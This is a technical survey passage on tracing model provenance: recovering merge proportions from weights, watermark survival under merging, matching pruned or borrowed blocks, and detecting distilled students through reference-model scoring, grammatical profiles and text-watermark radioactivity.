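A tester who has a merged model and a list of possible parents can often work out which parents were merged and in what proportions. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) describes a tool that does this from a sample of the weights. For a model with 7 billion weights, it reads 100 to 300 megabytes instead of about 15 gigabytes. The tool chooses positions by a fixed rule, so it samples the same places in any two models of the same shape. A merged model's sample therefore combines its parents' samples in the same proportions as the merge combined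 their full weights.

Let y be the merged model's sample, x₀ the base's, and x₁ and x₂ those of the two fine-tunes. The obvious approach is least squares, which looks for the multipliers that make the total squared error as small as possible. It fails here because fine-tunes of one base are nearly identical, with cosine similarities of 0.99 or more, so many different mixtures fit almost equally well. Bin Adil and Aamir require the multipliers to add up to one, which lets them subtract the base from everything:

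y − x₀ ≈ α₁(x₁ − x₀) + α₂(x₂ − x₀)

The differences on the right are samples of t₁ and t₂. Separate training runs usually change the weights in nearly unrelated directions, so the fit can now separate t₁ from t₂. In the worked case, the left side is 0.1t₁ + 0.9t₂, and the tool should recover 0.1 and 0.9. The base's multiplier is one minus their sum, which is zero even though the merged model contains the whole base. For θ₀ + t₁ + t₂, it would be −1. The multipliers therefore don't measure shares of ownership.

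The tool also has to check whether a merge took place, since adding a second candidate always improves the fit a little. It measures the fraction of the best single candidate's error that the mixture removes. This fraction is close to 1 for an exact merge and about 0.4 for a merge fine-tuned afterwards. It is about 0.25 for an ordinary fine-tune paired with an irrelevant sibling, so the tool reports a merge only at 0.30 or above.

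Small shares are hard to certify this way. Suppose t₁ and t₂ have length 1 and are at right angles, and later fine-tuning adds a change of length 0.3 in a third direction. After an even merge, the best single candidate leaves an error of length √(0.5 + 0.09), or 0.77, and the mixture reduces this by 61 per cent, to 0.3. After a merge with weights of 0.1 and 0.9, the best single candidate leaves an error of √(0.02 + 0.09), or 0.33. The mixture still leaves 0.3, so the reduction is about 10 per cent, well below the threshold.

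Bin Adil and Aamir checked the method on models with documented recipes or ancestry. One of these, NeuralPipe-7B-slerp, combines two Mistral fine-tunes in proportions that vary by layer. One parent's share of the attention weights starts at 0 in the first layer and ends at 1 in the last, while its share of the other large matrices starts at 1 and ends at 0. The tool's estimates had correlations of 0.999 and 0.970 with these published curves. Its overall estimate was 0.644 to 0.356, but few layers have proportions close to this average.

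Monarch-7B is a merge of three models with merge weights of 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30. The tool estimated 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291, all within 0.011 of the true values, but still labelled the result ambiguous. Two of the parents had changed the base model in almost the same way (correlation 0.987), and DARE's random deletions had added noise, which together limited the error reduction to 0.219. An owner would have had nearly exact estimates of the merge weights but no official finding that a merge had occurred.

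A candidate list that omits the model's direct parent causes a different failure. AlphaMonarch-7B is a fine-tune of Monarch, and when the list included Monarch, the tool gave Monarch a multiplier of 1.000. When the list contained only more distant ancestors, the tool gave 0.44 to one of Monarch's parents. The tool still did not call AlphaMonarch a merge, but someone who looked only at the multipliers could have mistaken these distant ancestors for models merged directly into it.

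For ordinary parentage, Bin Adil and Aamir built LineageBench, which contains 15 models whose makers or publishers documented their origins. They tested the tool on 13 of these models, paired with their true parents, and on 107 unrelated pairs. It picked the right parent from eight candidates all 13 times and flagged none of the unrelated pairs. It gave every true pair a probability of at least 0.943 and every unrelated pair at most 0.660. Even with no errors in 107 pairs, the actual false positive rate could be nearly 3 per cent. The benchmark also excludes wrong parents from the right family, which are the models most likely to cause confusion in a dispute over a merge.

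### How watermarks fade

An owner who can only query the suspect can't recover a merge recipe from its weights. Some owners prepare for this by training their model to give unusual answers to secret prompts. This is a watermark, though the literature often calls it an injected fingerprint. The training changes the model's weights, and merging the model with others that lack the watermark scales those changes down along with the rest of the owner's changes.

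*CTCC* (2025), by researchers at Zhejiang University and elsewhere, measured the effect by planting several watermarks in Llama 2 7B and merging each marked model with WizardMath-7B, a mathematics model. One watermark is triggered by rare tokens in the prompt. Another, HashChain, attaches odd answers to ordinary questions, and a third, CTCC, is triggered when a user contradicts an earlier message. *EditMF*, by Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), planted a made-up fact about the hero of a non-existent novel, then averaged the marked model with an unmarked copy of itself. It repeated this on six models and tested the rare-token watermark in the same way.

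The table shows how often the secret prompts still produced the planted answer. The first four rows are from *CTCC* and the last three are averages from *EditMF*. Full fine-tuning adjusts all the weights, while LoRA trains a small set of added ones.

| Watermark | Merging method | Marked model's share 0.9 | Share 0.5 | Share 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare tokens, by LoRA | Task arithmetic | 100% | 0% | 0% |
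| HashChain, by LoRA | Task arithmetic | 90% | 80% | 0% |
| CTCC, by LoRA | Task arithmetic | 100% | 98% | 0% |
| CTCC, by LoRA | TIES | 100% | 100% | 96% |
| Rare tokens, by LoRA | Average with clean copy | 22% | 2% | 0% |
| Rare tokens, by full fine-tuning | Average with clean copy | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Made-up fact | Average with clean copy | 87% | 0% | 0% |

Under task arithmetic, CTCC's success rate fell sharply, from 98 per cent of prompts at a share of 0.5 to 67 per cent at 0.4 and 7 per cent at 0.3. A model gives the planted answer only while that answer is more likely than the normal one, so diluting the model slightly more can make most of the prompts fail at once.

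CTCC probably survives TIES more because of the merging method than because of the watermark. If only the marked model has a large change to a weight, TIES has nothing to average that change with, so it can pass into the merge at full strength whatever the nominal share. TIES can also trim a watermark away. The rare-token watermark fell to 12.5 per cent at a share of 0.9.

Rankings of watermarks are unreliable for similar reasons. On a Mistral model merged by task arithmetic, *DNF* (2026) found that HashChain had largely vanished by the time the share reached 0.5, while the rare-token watermark held up better. *CTCC* ranked the two in the opposite order. The *EditMF* results show that how an owner plants a watermark can matter as much as its design.

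Newer designs spread the evidence over many prompts. Hong, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *From Bits to Beliefs*, encode the owner's identity in the answers to 192 ordinary two-choice questions. The answers form 24 symbols of eight answers each, with enough redundancy to recover the identity if up to eight symbols are wrong. The watermark survived every merge in their main comparison, at shares of 0.5 and 0.2 on three models, though all of these merges used TIES or TIES with DARE. Because one wrong answer spoils a whole symbol, recovery can fail even when most answers are right, as it did with 90.6 per cent right when they planted the watermark too strongly.

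*KINGUARD* (Xu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) trains a model on private stories about two fictional families and reports a success rate near 100 per cent at every merging ratio tested. That rate is an AUC, so it is not comparable with the percentages in the table. It measures how reliably the model completes the private stories better than other texts, and an unmarked model scored 55 per cent.

A missing watermark therefore does not prove that a merged model contains nothing from the source. In most of these experiments, the source still supplied a tenth of every weight when the watermark had gone. The base model's owner is in a better position, because if the base carried the watermark before anyone fine-tuned it, each fine-tune starts with a full copy and merging them does not dilute it. *CTCC* reports a result that hints at this. ProFlingo, which plants nothing but searches for prompts that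 draw odd answers from the original Llama 2, still succeeded 52 per cent of the time at a share of 0.1. WizardMath also descends from Llama 2, so the merge still contained the whole base model that those prompts were made to detect.

### Finding borrowed parts

A developer who borrows a component leaves the rest of the source behind, as in a South Korean dispute over a vision encoder, the part of a model that processes images. Zhu and colleagues provide a definition for such cases. A model f with weights θ contains a submodel g if, for every input x and every setting of the weights,

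f(x; θ) = f_out(g(f_in(x); proj(θ)))

Here proj selects the weights that belong to the part, f_in does the processing before the part, and f_out does everything after it. Both a whole block and the small network inside a block qualify. The definition sets no minimum size and doesn't require the part to be useful.

Localised testing compares submodels separately. Zhu and colleagues apply the matching test they designed for shuffled copies to every pair of blocks, one from each model. Unlike the basic permutation test, this can be used on models with different numbers of layers and different widths.

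They used this to trace Llama 3.2-3B, which Meta had said it made by pruning Llama 3.1 8B. The larger model has 32 blocks and the smaller has 28, which gives 896 pairs. At a threshold of 0.0001, fewer than one of those pairs should match by chance. Each of the smaller model's 28 blocks matched a block of the larger one, in the same order. The larger model's blocks 11, 17, 23 and 29 had no match, so Meta had apparently removed one block in every six from the middle of the network. The test also suggested which 8,192 of the original 14,336 hidden units Meta had kept in each block. In the first block, they were spread across the whole range.

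Localised testing can miss inherited parts. In the smaller Llama 3.2-1B, it matched only 13 of the 16 blocks to blocks in the 8B model. The matches in the middle of the network fall on every third block of the 8B model, up to block 21. If Meta continued the pattern, the three unmatched blocks came from blocks 24, 27 and 30, and later training changed them too much for the test to match them.

StripedHyena-Nous-7B is a hybrid model that took some of its layers from Mistral 7B. Zhu and colleagues tested its weight matrices individually and reported results for the embedding layer, which turns tokens into numbers, and the first block. These results showed differences between matrices that a single result for the whole model would have hidden. The p-value was 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁶ for the embedding layer and 6 × 10⁻¹⁹⁰ for one of the first block's attention matrices, but the gate and up matrices in the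 same block had p-values of 0.52 and 0.72, as expected for independent weights.

A test that compares only whole models can fail completely. SOLAR-10.7B, for example, is a 32-layer model that its developers extended to 48 layers. When Bin Adil and Aamir ran their tool on it, the layer counts differed, so the tool returned no match. They had expected this and left SOLAR out of LineageBench's scores.

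### How much inheritance is enough?

The simplest rule is to count a model as related if it inherited any part of another. This rule agrees with the shared-initialisation criterion and needs no cut-off, but it gives someone who mixes in 1 per cent of a fine-tune the same verdict as someone who copies all of it. Checking every part also increases the risk of a false match. With 896 pairs of blocks and a threshold of 0.0001 for each pair, up to 9 per cent of independent models could show at least one match. Keeping that risk to 1 per cent would require a threshold of about 0.00001. Qiu and colleagues found that methods that flagged a suspect on any single match similarly made more false accusations as the list of candidate parents grew.

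Requiring a minimum share would exclude trivial borrowing, but people would have to agree on how to measure that share. Every block of Llama 3.2-3B came from Llama 3.1 8B, yet those blocks kept only 57 per cent of the hidden units. In NeuralPipe, each parent's share varies by layer. A borrower could also fall below the minimum by adding new layers while keeping everything taken from the source.

One could instead count a part only if it matters to the suspect's performance, which is closest to what an owner usually cares about. *Large-scale Model Merging via Recovery-aware Task Weighting* (2026) uses a related measure, the share of all test questions that a fine-tuned expert answers correctly but the merged model gets wrong. That measures what the merge lost from the expert. An owner would need to measure what the suspect gained from the inherited part, by removing that part and counting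 the answers that then go wrong.

The result would depend on the questions and on what replaced the part. Deleting a block might ruin a model, but Zhu and colleagues trained substitutes that closely imitated most of the blocks they replaced in Vicuna. The same block could therefore seem essential when it is deleted but dispensable when a substitute replaces it. If both parents of a merged model contributed the same skill, removing either contribution might change very little, and neither owner would then have a claim under this rule.

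Counting any inherited part is still the best rule for the test, provided the tester corrects for the number of comparisons and reports which parts matched and, for a merge, in what proportions. Others can check a finding such as "the embedding layer matches", but whoever writes the licence or judges the claim should decide whether that match is enough to matter.

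## Does a distilled student count, and can a test find it?

Merging a model or borrowing its layers copies some of its weights, but distilling it need not copy any, because the student only learns to answer as the teacher does. Distillation can also work with little data. Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, improved small models' mathematics scores by training them on about 1,000 answers from a larger one. Whether a distilled student is a derived model depends on whether imitation counts as derivation, and a test that looks for copied weights can't settle that.

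### Learning from probabilities and from text

The older form of distillation uses the teacher's probabilities. Shi, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Distillation Detection for Open-weights Models*, write the quantity that training tries to reduce as

loss = (1 − λ) × (error against the true label) + λ × (difference from the teacher's output)

The developer sets λ between 0, where the student trains without the teacher's outputs, and 1, where it trains only to imitate them. Suppose a photograph is labelled "cat", and the teacher gives it an 80 per cent chance of being a cat, 18 per cent a lynx and 2 per cent a lorry. The student can learn from these probabilities, but not from the label, that this cat looks much more like a lynx than a lorry, which helps it with other pictures.

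A language model gives a probability to every possible next token, but customers of a commercial model usually see only the tokens it outputs. Distillation from text needs only those tokens. The student's developer sends the teacher a set of prompts, saves the answers, and fine-tunes the student to predict each answer token by token.

One token of text carries less information than a full list of probabilities, but a response can contain thousands of tokens. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, writes out its working before it answers. On one set of prompts used by Rawat and colleagues, its responses averaged 5,086 words, including 284 for the final answer. A student trained on such text learns how the teacher sets out a problem and when it goes back to check a step, as well as what it concludes.

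### A model with two parents

A distilled student can be derived from two models, one that supplied its starting weights and another whose outputs it was trained on. DeepSeek made DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Alibaba's mathematics model, on text written by R1. A weight test should therefore be positive if Alibaba runs it with Qwen as the source and negative if DeepSeek runs it with R1 as the source, and both results would be correct.

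DeepSeek made six models this way. The two smallest began as Qwen2.5-Math models, two others as general Qwen2.5 models, and two as Llama models. Grouping the six by weights separates the Llama students from the Qwen students, even though all six have the same teacher.

Other developers have since trained these students further, and the new models have the same two lines of descent. *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs of R1 in text generated by twelve of these new models. Ten of the twelve were not trained on any more R1 text after the original distillation.

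### Why tests of inherited weights clear students

Training a student on a teacher's text makes its answers more like the teacher's, but does not move its individual weights towards the teacher's. The matching test by Zhu and colleagues should therefore not flag a distilled student as related to its teacher, unless the student began as a copy or a pruned version of that teacher.

Another kind of test looks for signs that a suspect model has memorised the owner's training data. Maini and colleagues argued that a stolen model keeps some trace of the owner's private data even if the thief only queried the source. Jiang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Membership is Ownership*, tried a similar approach on diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. The owner trains on 50,000 small photographs and keeps 5,000 of them secret as evidence. To test a suspect model, a verifier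 adds noise to each secret photograph, has the model remove it, and measures the error. A model usually makes smaller errors on photographs it trained on.

The verifier flags a photograph if the model's error on it is below a threshold that the error on only one in 1,000 unseen photographs should fall below. A model that was not trained on any of the 5,000 photographs should produce about five flags, and around 20 would be enough for a p-value below one in a million. The owner's model had errors below this threshold on 75.3 per cent of its training photographs, which would give nearly 3,800 flags.

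Jiang and colleagues then simulated a thief who has the source's weights but doesn't reuse them, by generating 50,000 images with the source and training a new model on them from scratch. The AUC is the chance that a photograph from the source's training set scores as more familiar than an unseen one. It was 0.982 for the source and 0.492 for the student, no better than guessing. None of the secret photographs scored as familiar on the student at the strict thresholds, and the test did not flag it. Fine-tuned copies of the source still scored 0.981 or more.

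The experiment tested one student on one dataset and did not measure the quality of the student's images, so it is unclear how much of the teacher's ability the student acquired. Still, it shows that an owner can't assume traces of private data will survive distillation. Maini and colleagues worked with classifiers, where a student learns the teacher's confidence about particular pictures. Generated images may preserve much less of that detail. Jiang and colleagues had excluded models retrained from scratch from the threats their test covers, so the student was outside the test's scope and clearing it was not a malfunction.

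### Comparing a student with an earlier version of itself

A test has to identify a student's teacher from the text the student generates or the probabilities it assigns to text. The owner can watermark the teacher's text, as Anthropic does for newer Claude models according to *Watermark Basins* (2026), and *TextSeal* (2026) found that students can inherit such watermarks. Many owners did not add a watermark before students were trained on their teacher's text, so researchers have also looked for unintended traces of the teacher in the student.

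The obvious approach is to measure how well the student predicts each candidate teacher's text and choose the best. It works badly, because some text is easy for any model to predict. Rawat and colleagues correct for this with a reference model, ideally the same model before the suspected distillation. For each prompt x and candidate teacher's answer y, their score is

score = loss of the reference on y − loss of the student on y

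The loss is the average negative log-probability per token, so a lower loss means better prediction. The score is therefore the drop in loss from the earlier version to the student. Suppose the reference has a loss of 1.20 on R1's text and the student has 0.80. On Llama's text, which is plainer, the losses are 0.60 and 0.55. Comparing the student's losses directly would point to Llama, because 0.55 is lower than 0.80. But the student's loss fell by 0.40 on R1's text and only 0.05 on Llama's, so the corrected score points to R1.

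Rawat and colleagues first tried the method on students they made by training four small base models on answers from three teachers (Qwen3-8B, Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-OSS-120B), using two sets of mathematics and reasoning questions. This gave 24 students, and they kept the 19 whose benchmark scores had improved. They tested each student on questions it had not trained on, and added a fourth candidate teacher that had taught none of the students.

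The method identified the right teacher for all 19 students, while the uncorrected comparison did so for only two. The method was equally accurate with programming questions, although the students had trained on mathematics. In a separate run, the right teacher ranked first after a student had trained on only 32 examples. The five students left out may have been harder cases, because a student that gained nothing from its teacher may also carry less of a trace.

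The seven real models were DeepSeek's six R1 students and s1.1-32B, another model trained on R1's answers. Outsiders didn't know exactly how the developers had chosen the prompts or filtered the text for all seven. The method ranked ten candidate teachers, including several Claude and OpenAI models, and put R1 first every time.

It needed R1's written-out reasoning to do so. When Rawat and colleagues gave it only R1's final answers, it identified R1 for none of the seven students. R1 won 0.5 per cent of the comparisons, far below the 10 per cent expected by chance, so the test favoured the wrong candidates. A likely reason is that the students had learned to produce long working, and R1's bare answers resembled that less than the other candidates' responses did.

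This is a serious problem for outsiders who suspect a commercial reasoning model of being the teacher, because many such models hide their reasoning or show only a summary. Final answers can still carry a trace of the teacher. Llama 3.3 70B writes no separate reasoning, yet the method identified it as the teacher of all seven of its students. Success seems to depend on the tester having the same kind of text that the student trained on.

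The method also needs a suitable reference model. For students built on an instruction-tuned Llama model, using a base model without that tuning as the reference cut correct identification of GPT-OSS from 100 per cent to zero. A developer can also interfere with the test. When Rawat and colleagues had Llama answer in an unusual format before distillation, the method found the right teacher for only two of four students. Showing the candidate teachers a few of the student's answers to imitate raised this to three.

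### When the true teacher may not be on the list

A test that picks the best match among several candidate teachers always names one, even if none of them taught the student. To support an accusation, the test must also be able to return "none of these". For this, Rawat and colleagues use the top candidate's lead over the second. The true teacher should lead by a wide margin if it is on the list, and the scores should be closer together if it is missing.

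They tested each of the 19 controlled students four times, using two sets of questions, with the true teacher either included or removed. The best single threshold for the lead was 0.067, which gave the right answer in 65 of 76 cases (85.5 per cent). On the seven real students, the same threshold gave the right answer in 15 of 28 cases (53.6 per cent). The true teacher was present in half the cases, so always answering "distilled" would have scored 50 per cent.

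Most of the 13 errors were probably false detections, in which another candidate won by more than 0.067 after R1 was removed. When R1 was a candidate, its lead was generally well above 0.067. For s1.1-32B, the one student missed later, the lead was 0.105.

Setting the threshold on six of the R1 students and testing the seventh worked much better, with 26 of 28 cases right. For a formal accusation, the method also requires the lead to be significantly above the threshold, and the same teacher to be named, on both sets of questions. Under this rule, it detected six of the seven students and made no accusations when R1 was missing. But an investigator would rarely have six known students of the suspected teacher to set the threshold on.

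Rawat and colleagues set the threshold without using any of a teacher's controlled students, then tested those students with the teacher removed from the list of candidates. Even under the stricter rule, the method identified the wrong model as the teacher in 5 of 19 cases, four involving students of GPT-OSS and one involving a student of Qwen3. Including other students of the same teacher in the calibration reduced false detections to zero.

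The typical lead varies greatly between teachers. Students of the two reasoning models had large leads, but those of Llama's students were so small that the method detected only one in seven. A threshold low enough to detect Llama's students is too low for a GPT-OSS student whose true teacher is missing from the candidates, because the next closest candidate's lead can exceed it.

Every model in these trials was distilled from some teacher, so the 5 in 19 is the rate at which the method picked the wrong teacher. The trials don't measure how often it would flag a model that wasn't distilled at all. A smaller check in the same work gives some idea of that risk. OpenAI's o1 uses unusual characters, such as typographic bullets, more often than other models. Rawat and colleagues measured models' loss on o1's text as written and again with those characters replaced by plain codes. The replacement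 raised the loss of four students of o1 by 0.057 to 0.073. It also raised the loss of Gemma-3-12b-it, a Google model that they treat as not distilled from o1, by 0.037. The p-value for Gemma was 5 × 10⁻¹¹, so a tester who looked only at the p-value would have accused it. Rawat and colleagues consider the size of the increase more informative, and call the check a cue, not evidence in its own right.

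### Traces in grammar and in images

Other methods need only the text a student writes. Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues (2025), in *Who Taught You That?*, replace each word with its part of speech and look for common sequences of four. For example, "the rapid growth of" becomes determiner, adjective, noun, preposition. The idea is that a student trained on a different subject may use other words but keep the constructions its teacher uses most.

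Wadhwa and colleagues trained a simple classifier to recognise five teachers from these patterns, then tested it on text from students built on GPT-2, a small, old language model. Across seven tasks, it identified the right teacher 51 to 71 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent by chance. Measuring how similar the student's words were to each teacher's did little better than chance, with an average AUC of about 0.52. The patterns clearly contain information about the teacher, but the researchers acknowledge that it is unclear how useful such accuracies are in practice.

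Jang and colleagues build a stronger test from the same material. They count sequences of three to five parts of speech in many answers from each candidate and combine the counts into a profile. They discard the 15 per cent of patterns that vary least between candidates. They then compare the student's distance from each profile with the other candidates' distances from it, so that a candidate does not score well just because its style is close to everyone's.

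The table shows how many of the twelve later descendants each method correctly traced to R1. Two sets of prompts were mathematical and two were conversational.

| Method | Maths, first set | Maths, second set | Conversation, first set | Conversation, second set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jang and colleagues: text only | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Rawat and colleagues: original Qwen base as reference | 12 | 12 | 0 | 4 |
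| Rawat and colleagues: distilled parent as reference | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Wadhwa and colleagues: text only | 9 | 9 | 1 | 1 |

The second method used the distilled parent as its reference, so it measured only what changed after distillation and was bound to miss R1. Later training can't fully explain its failure on conversation, because with the Qwen base as reference it also missed both distilled parents on one set of conversational prompts and one of them on the other.

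The new text-only test never named R1 for the two Qwen models from which the distilled models were trained. This comparison matters most for a model with two parents, because it shows that the test responded to R1's teaching and not to Qwen's weights. Still, all twelve descendants come from two distilled models and one teacher, so they are much weaker evidence than twelve unrelated cases. Jang and colleagues also warn that successive versions of a teacher may produce text too similar to tell apart, and that a result of "none of these" doesn't prove that no candidate supplied training text.

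If the student's weights are public, a tester can use them to design better test inputs. For image models, Shi and colleagues train a generator to produce pictures that the student classifies with confidence, then show the same pictures to each candidate teacher through its API. They identify the teacher as the candidate whose outputs are closest to the student's. The method uses the student's weights only to make the pictures, so it doesn't depend on the student having copied any weights from the teacher.

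With 100 generated images and four candidate teachers, the test identified the right one 87 per cent of the time on a standard set of small photographs. With three candidates on a larger set, it was right 75 per cent of the time. For ten public text-to-image models, it identified every teacher correctly with at least 50 generated images. A yes-or-no version was right for 86 per cent of 30 teacher-student pairs, although answering "no" every time would have scored 67 per cent.

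The method can fail when λ is below 0.5, which means the teacher's outputs counted for less than the true labels in training. The student may then be no closer to its teacher than an independent model of the same design is. Shi and colleagues haven't tested the method on language models.

### Does imitation make a student derived?

The main argument for counting distilled students is that the owner loses the same thing whether a rival copies the model's weights or trains on its answers. A company that spends heavily on a reasoning model wants to be paid for what the model can do, and a rival can obtain some of that ability through distillation. Qwen2.5-3B, for example, solved 39.8 per cent of a set of competition mathematics problems before distillation and 53.4 per cent after training on 1,000 responses from GPT-OSS. Distillation spares the rival the cost of finding out how to produce such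 reasoning, and copying weights is attractive for the same reason.

A rule that counts only weights would also be easy to evade. In the experiment by Jiang and colleagues, the thief stole the source's weights but ended up with a new model that contains none of them. Under that rule, taking the weights would still be theft, but the model the thief went on to use or sell would not count as derived from the source.

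Opponents can answer that the student's developer took much less than this suggests. Before distillation, Qwen2.5-3B already solved three quarters as many problems as it did afterwards, and that ability came from Alibaba. Some of the gain may also not come from any particular teacher. When Rawat and colleagues distilled Gemma-3-4B on one set of questions, its score on school mathematics problems rose from 38 per cent to between 51 and 53 per cent with each of the three teachers. The model may mostly have learned to set out a worked solution, a skill that no company owns.

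That objection weakens the claim but does not refute it, because at least part of the student's gain depended on the choice of teacher. On the harder problems, with the same 1,000 questions, Qwen2.5-3B reached 42.6 per cent with Llama as its teacher, 45.6 per cent with Qwen3 and 53.4 per cent with GPT-OSS.

Another argument against counting students is that imitation is ordinary practice. Jang and colleagues note that the developers of OLMo 2, an openly documented language model, used responses from OpenAI's GPT-4o in fine-tuning. Rawat and colleagues list Microsoft's Phi models and Stanford's Alpaca as other examples. If all of these are derivatives, the term covers a great deal of normal research and no longer singles out anything unusual.

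But fine-tuning is ordinary practice too, and hardly anyone concludes that a fine-tuned model isn't derived from its base. The objection works only if "derived" means "stolen", and it shouldn't mean that. DeepSeek made six of the seven real students from its own model's text, so those students are derived but not stolen. Whether a developer had permission is a separate question, though it still matters because several providers now forbid customers to train competing models on their outputs and have reported attempts to do so.

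Benchmark labels don't settle whether a distilled student counts. *Reading Between the Lines* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists distillation among LeaFBench's 13 ways to adapt a model, but the list also includes changing only the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the user's text). The benchmark's distilled models also inherited weights.

The strongest objection to counting a distilled student is that no weights were copied, because resemblance alone doesn't show that one model came from another. Two good models may give similar answers because both are right, or because both learned from the same textbooks. If similar behaviour were enough, a developer who independently reached the same standard could count as a copyist. A workable definition therefore has to require that someone trained the suspect on the source's outputs. This definition counts a student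 as derived but excludes a model that merely behaves like the source, however hard it may be to tell the two apart from outside.

On balance, distilled students should count as derived models, but in a separate category. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B started from Qwen's weights and was trained on R1's outputs, so calling it only "derived from R1" would lead many readers to think that it contains R1's weights. The two claims also need different evidence. Alibaba could prove its claim by comparing the student's weights with Qwen's, and the p-value would be valid regardless of what other models exist. Evidence that R1 was the teacher would depend on which other possible teachers the tester included.

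## Does a small or second-hand share of another model's outputs count?

DeepSeek trained its six students on R1's text so that they would reason as R1 does. Many other developers train on some text from another company's model without trying to copy that model, and some do so unknowingly. If any such training counts as derivation, most recent language models are probably derived from several chatbots. Limiting derivation to deliberate imitation would require an owner to prove what the developer intended.

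### Routes into a training set

The most direct way to train on another model's outputs is to imitate it deliberately through an API. But a developer may use only a few thousand of its answers, perhaps to teach a model one format, and mix them with far more text from elsewhere. Another developer may download a public dataset whose description doesn't name the model that generated it.

Exposure can be even less direct. People post chatbot text on websites, where developers scrape it with other text. A company that resells access to a model could keep its customers' conversations and sell the logs. According to *Watermark Basins*, people who collect answers for distillation already spread their requests across many accounts and third-party resellers. A developer can also train on the answers of a model that was itself a student of the source. Even paying people to write the text doesn't rule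 out exposure. *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (Sander, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) mentions crowd workers who used ChatGPT to do their tasks.

The number of answers taken from another model is a poor measure of their influence. About 1,000 were enough to improve the student models that Rawat and colleagues trained.

### How a watermark passes to a student

In a common scheme for watermarking text, the teacher's software uses a secret key and the last few tokens, called the window, to pick a "green" part of the vocabulary. It then makes the green tokens slightly more likely to come next. The green list changes with every window, so no word is favoured overall and readers don't notice the watermark.

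A student learns the preference along with everything else in the text. For example, after "the weather was cold and", it may come to prefer "grey" to "wet" because "grey" was on the green list at that position. The owner can use the key to work out the green list at each position in the student's text and count how often the student picks from it.

If a model never trained on the marked text, its token choices are unrelated to the key. Each choice is green with probability γ, the green share of the vocabulary, so N choices should include about γN green ones, with a standard deviation of √(Nγ(1 − γ)). With γ = 0.25 and 225,000 tokens, the expected count is 56,250 and the standard deviation is about 205. A student that chose green tokens 25.5 per cent of the time would produce 1,125 more than expected, or 5.5 standard deviations. The p-value would be about 2 in 100 million, so even a slight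 preference is detectable in enough text.

The student learns preferences only for windows that appeared in its training data, and long windows rarely recur. When Sander and colleagues trained students entirely on marked text, the typical p-value was about 10⁻⁴⁴ with a one-token window, 10⁻¹⁰ with two tokens and only 0.04 with four.

Careless counting can also produce false positives. If a tester prompts the suspect model with marked text, the model may repeat green tokens from the prompt. Before Sander and colleagues excluded these repeats, a model that had never trained on marked text got an average p-value below 10⁻³⁰. After they excluded them, the average was 0.42, close to the 0.5 expected by chance.

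According to Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026), Claude's watermark doesn't make any word more likely overall. When several words would do, ordinary software picks one with a random number, and the watermark replaces that number with one computed from the key and the preceding words. The same key and words always give the same number, so marked text still contains patterns that a student can learn. Claude's method is a version of Google's SynthID-Text. In *TextSeal*, SynthID and two other watermarks each passed into students through roughly 2,000 to 2,400 answers, but the test required the student's weights and its exact training text.

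### From the 2024 result to newer tests

Researchers call this inheritance "radioactivity". Sander and colleagues showed in 2024 that it could be detected in a language model even when only a small part of the training text was marked. They had Llama 2's chat model write 100,000 pairs of instructions and answers, about 14 million tokens, and fine-tuned the original Llama on mixtures of marked and unmarked pairs. With access to the fine-tuned model's weights but not its training text, they got p-values below 10⁻⁵ when 5 per cent of the text was marked.

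Two methods from 2026 make the mark easier to find. Xu, Robey and colleagues (2026), in *Antidistillation Fingerprinting*, change how the teacher favours green tokens. (Despite the name, their method plants a watermark.) The older scheme raises every green token's score equally, including words that the teacher would hardly ever use. Xu and colleagues instead estimate how much training on each token would increase a student's preference for green ones. They don't know who the student will be, so they use a small stand-in called a proxy. If the proxy gives a token probability q and all the green tokens together probability L, the adjustment is proportional to

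q × (1 − L) for a green token, and −q × L for any other.

Suppose the proxy gives four possible words probabilities of 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05, and the first and last are green. Then L is 0.55. The likely green word gets an adjustment of 0.225 and the unlikely one only 0.0225, while the other two get −0.165 and −0.0825. The teacher therefore makes its largest adjustments to words that a student is likely to use.

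The owner tests a suspect by measuring its average green share g over n contexts. The p-value is at most exp(−2n(g − γ)²). With γ = 0.5, 10,000 contexts and a green share of 0.53, this bound is about 1.5 × 10⁻⁸. The owner can use the suspect's weights or just its answers, and doesn't need its training data.

In the hardest setting, Xu and colleagues had only the student's answers, did not use its training text, and used a proxy from a different model family. They detected 55 per cent of 100 students without flagging any of 100 others trained on unmarked text from the same teacher. The older scheme detected 24 per cent. With no errors in 100 trials, the actual false positive rate could still be nearly 3 per cent. The method also made the teacher worse. At this strength, the teacher solved 67 per cent of school mathematics problems, compared with about 80 per cent with a weaker mark. Xu and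 colleagues therefore expect owners to apply the method only to requests that look like attempts to copy the model.

The method in *Watermark Basins* works with watermarks that don't lower the quality of the teacher's answers, and needs only the suspect's text. The test has four steps:

1. Collect the suspect's answers to about 1,900 questions, and the teacher's answers to other questions under its real key and 999 decoy keys.
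2. For each collection, work out how a small fixed model's weights would have to change to make that text more likely.
3. Remove the directions of change that text from ordinary, unmarked models also produces.
4. Rank the 1,000 keys by how closely their remaining direction matches the suspect's.

As with the shuffled copies of Llama 2, the real key's rank gives the p-value, which is 0.001 if that key comes first. The researchers trained 1,200 students of 24 designs on mathematics answers. At a nominal false positive rate of 0.1 per cent, they detected 79 per cent of students with a one-token window and 45 per cent with a three-token window. The 2024 method detected 29 per cent and 1.3 per cent respectively. Most of the missed students had failed to learn the mathematics.

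These false positive rates are averages over keys, but an owner normally keeps using one key. The researchers tried all 1,000 keys on 129 samples of text from clean models, with the threshold set for a 5 per cent false positive rate. The median key wrongly flagged 4.3 per cent of the samples, and the worst flagged 23 to 26 per cent, depending on the window. The worst key would rarely exceed 13.5 per cent by chance alone. An owner with an unlucky key could repeatedly accuse innocent developers, so the owner should test the key on unrelated models first.

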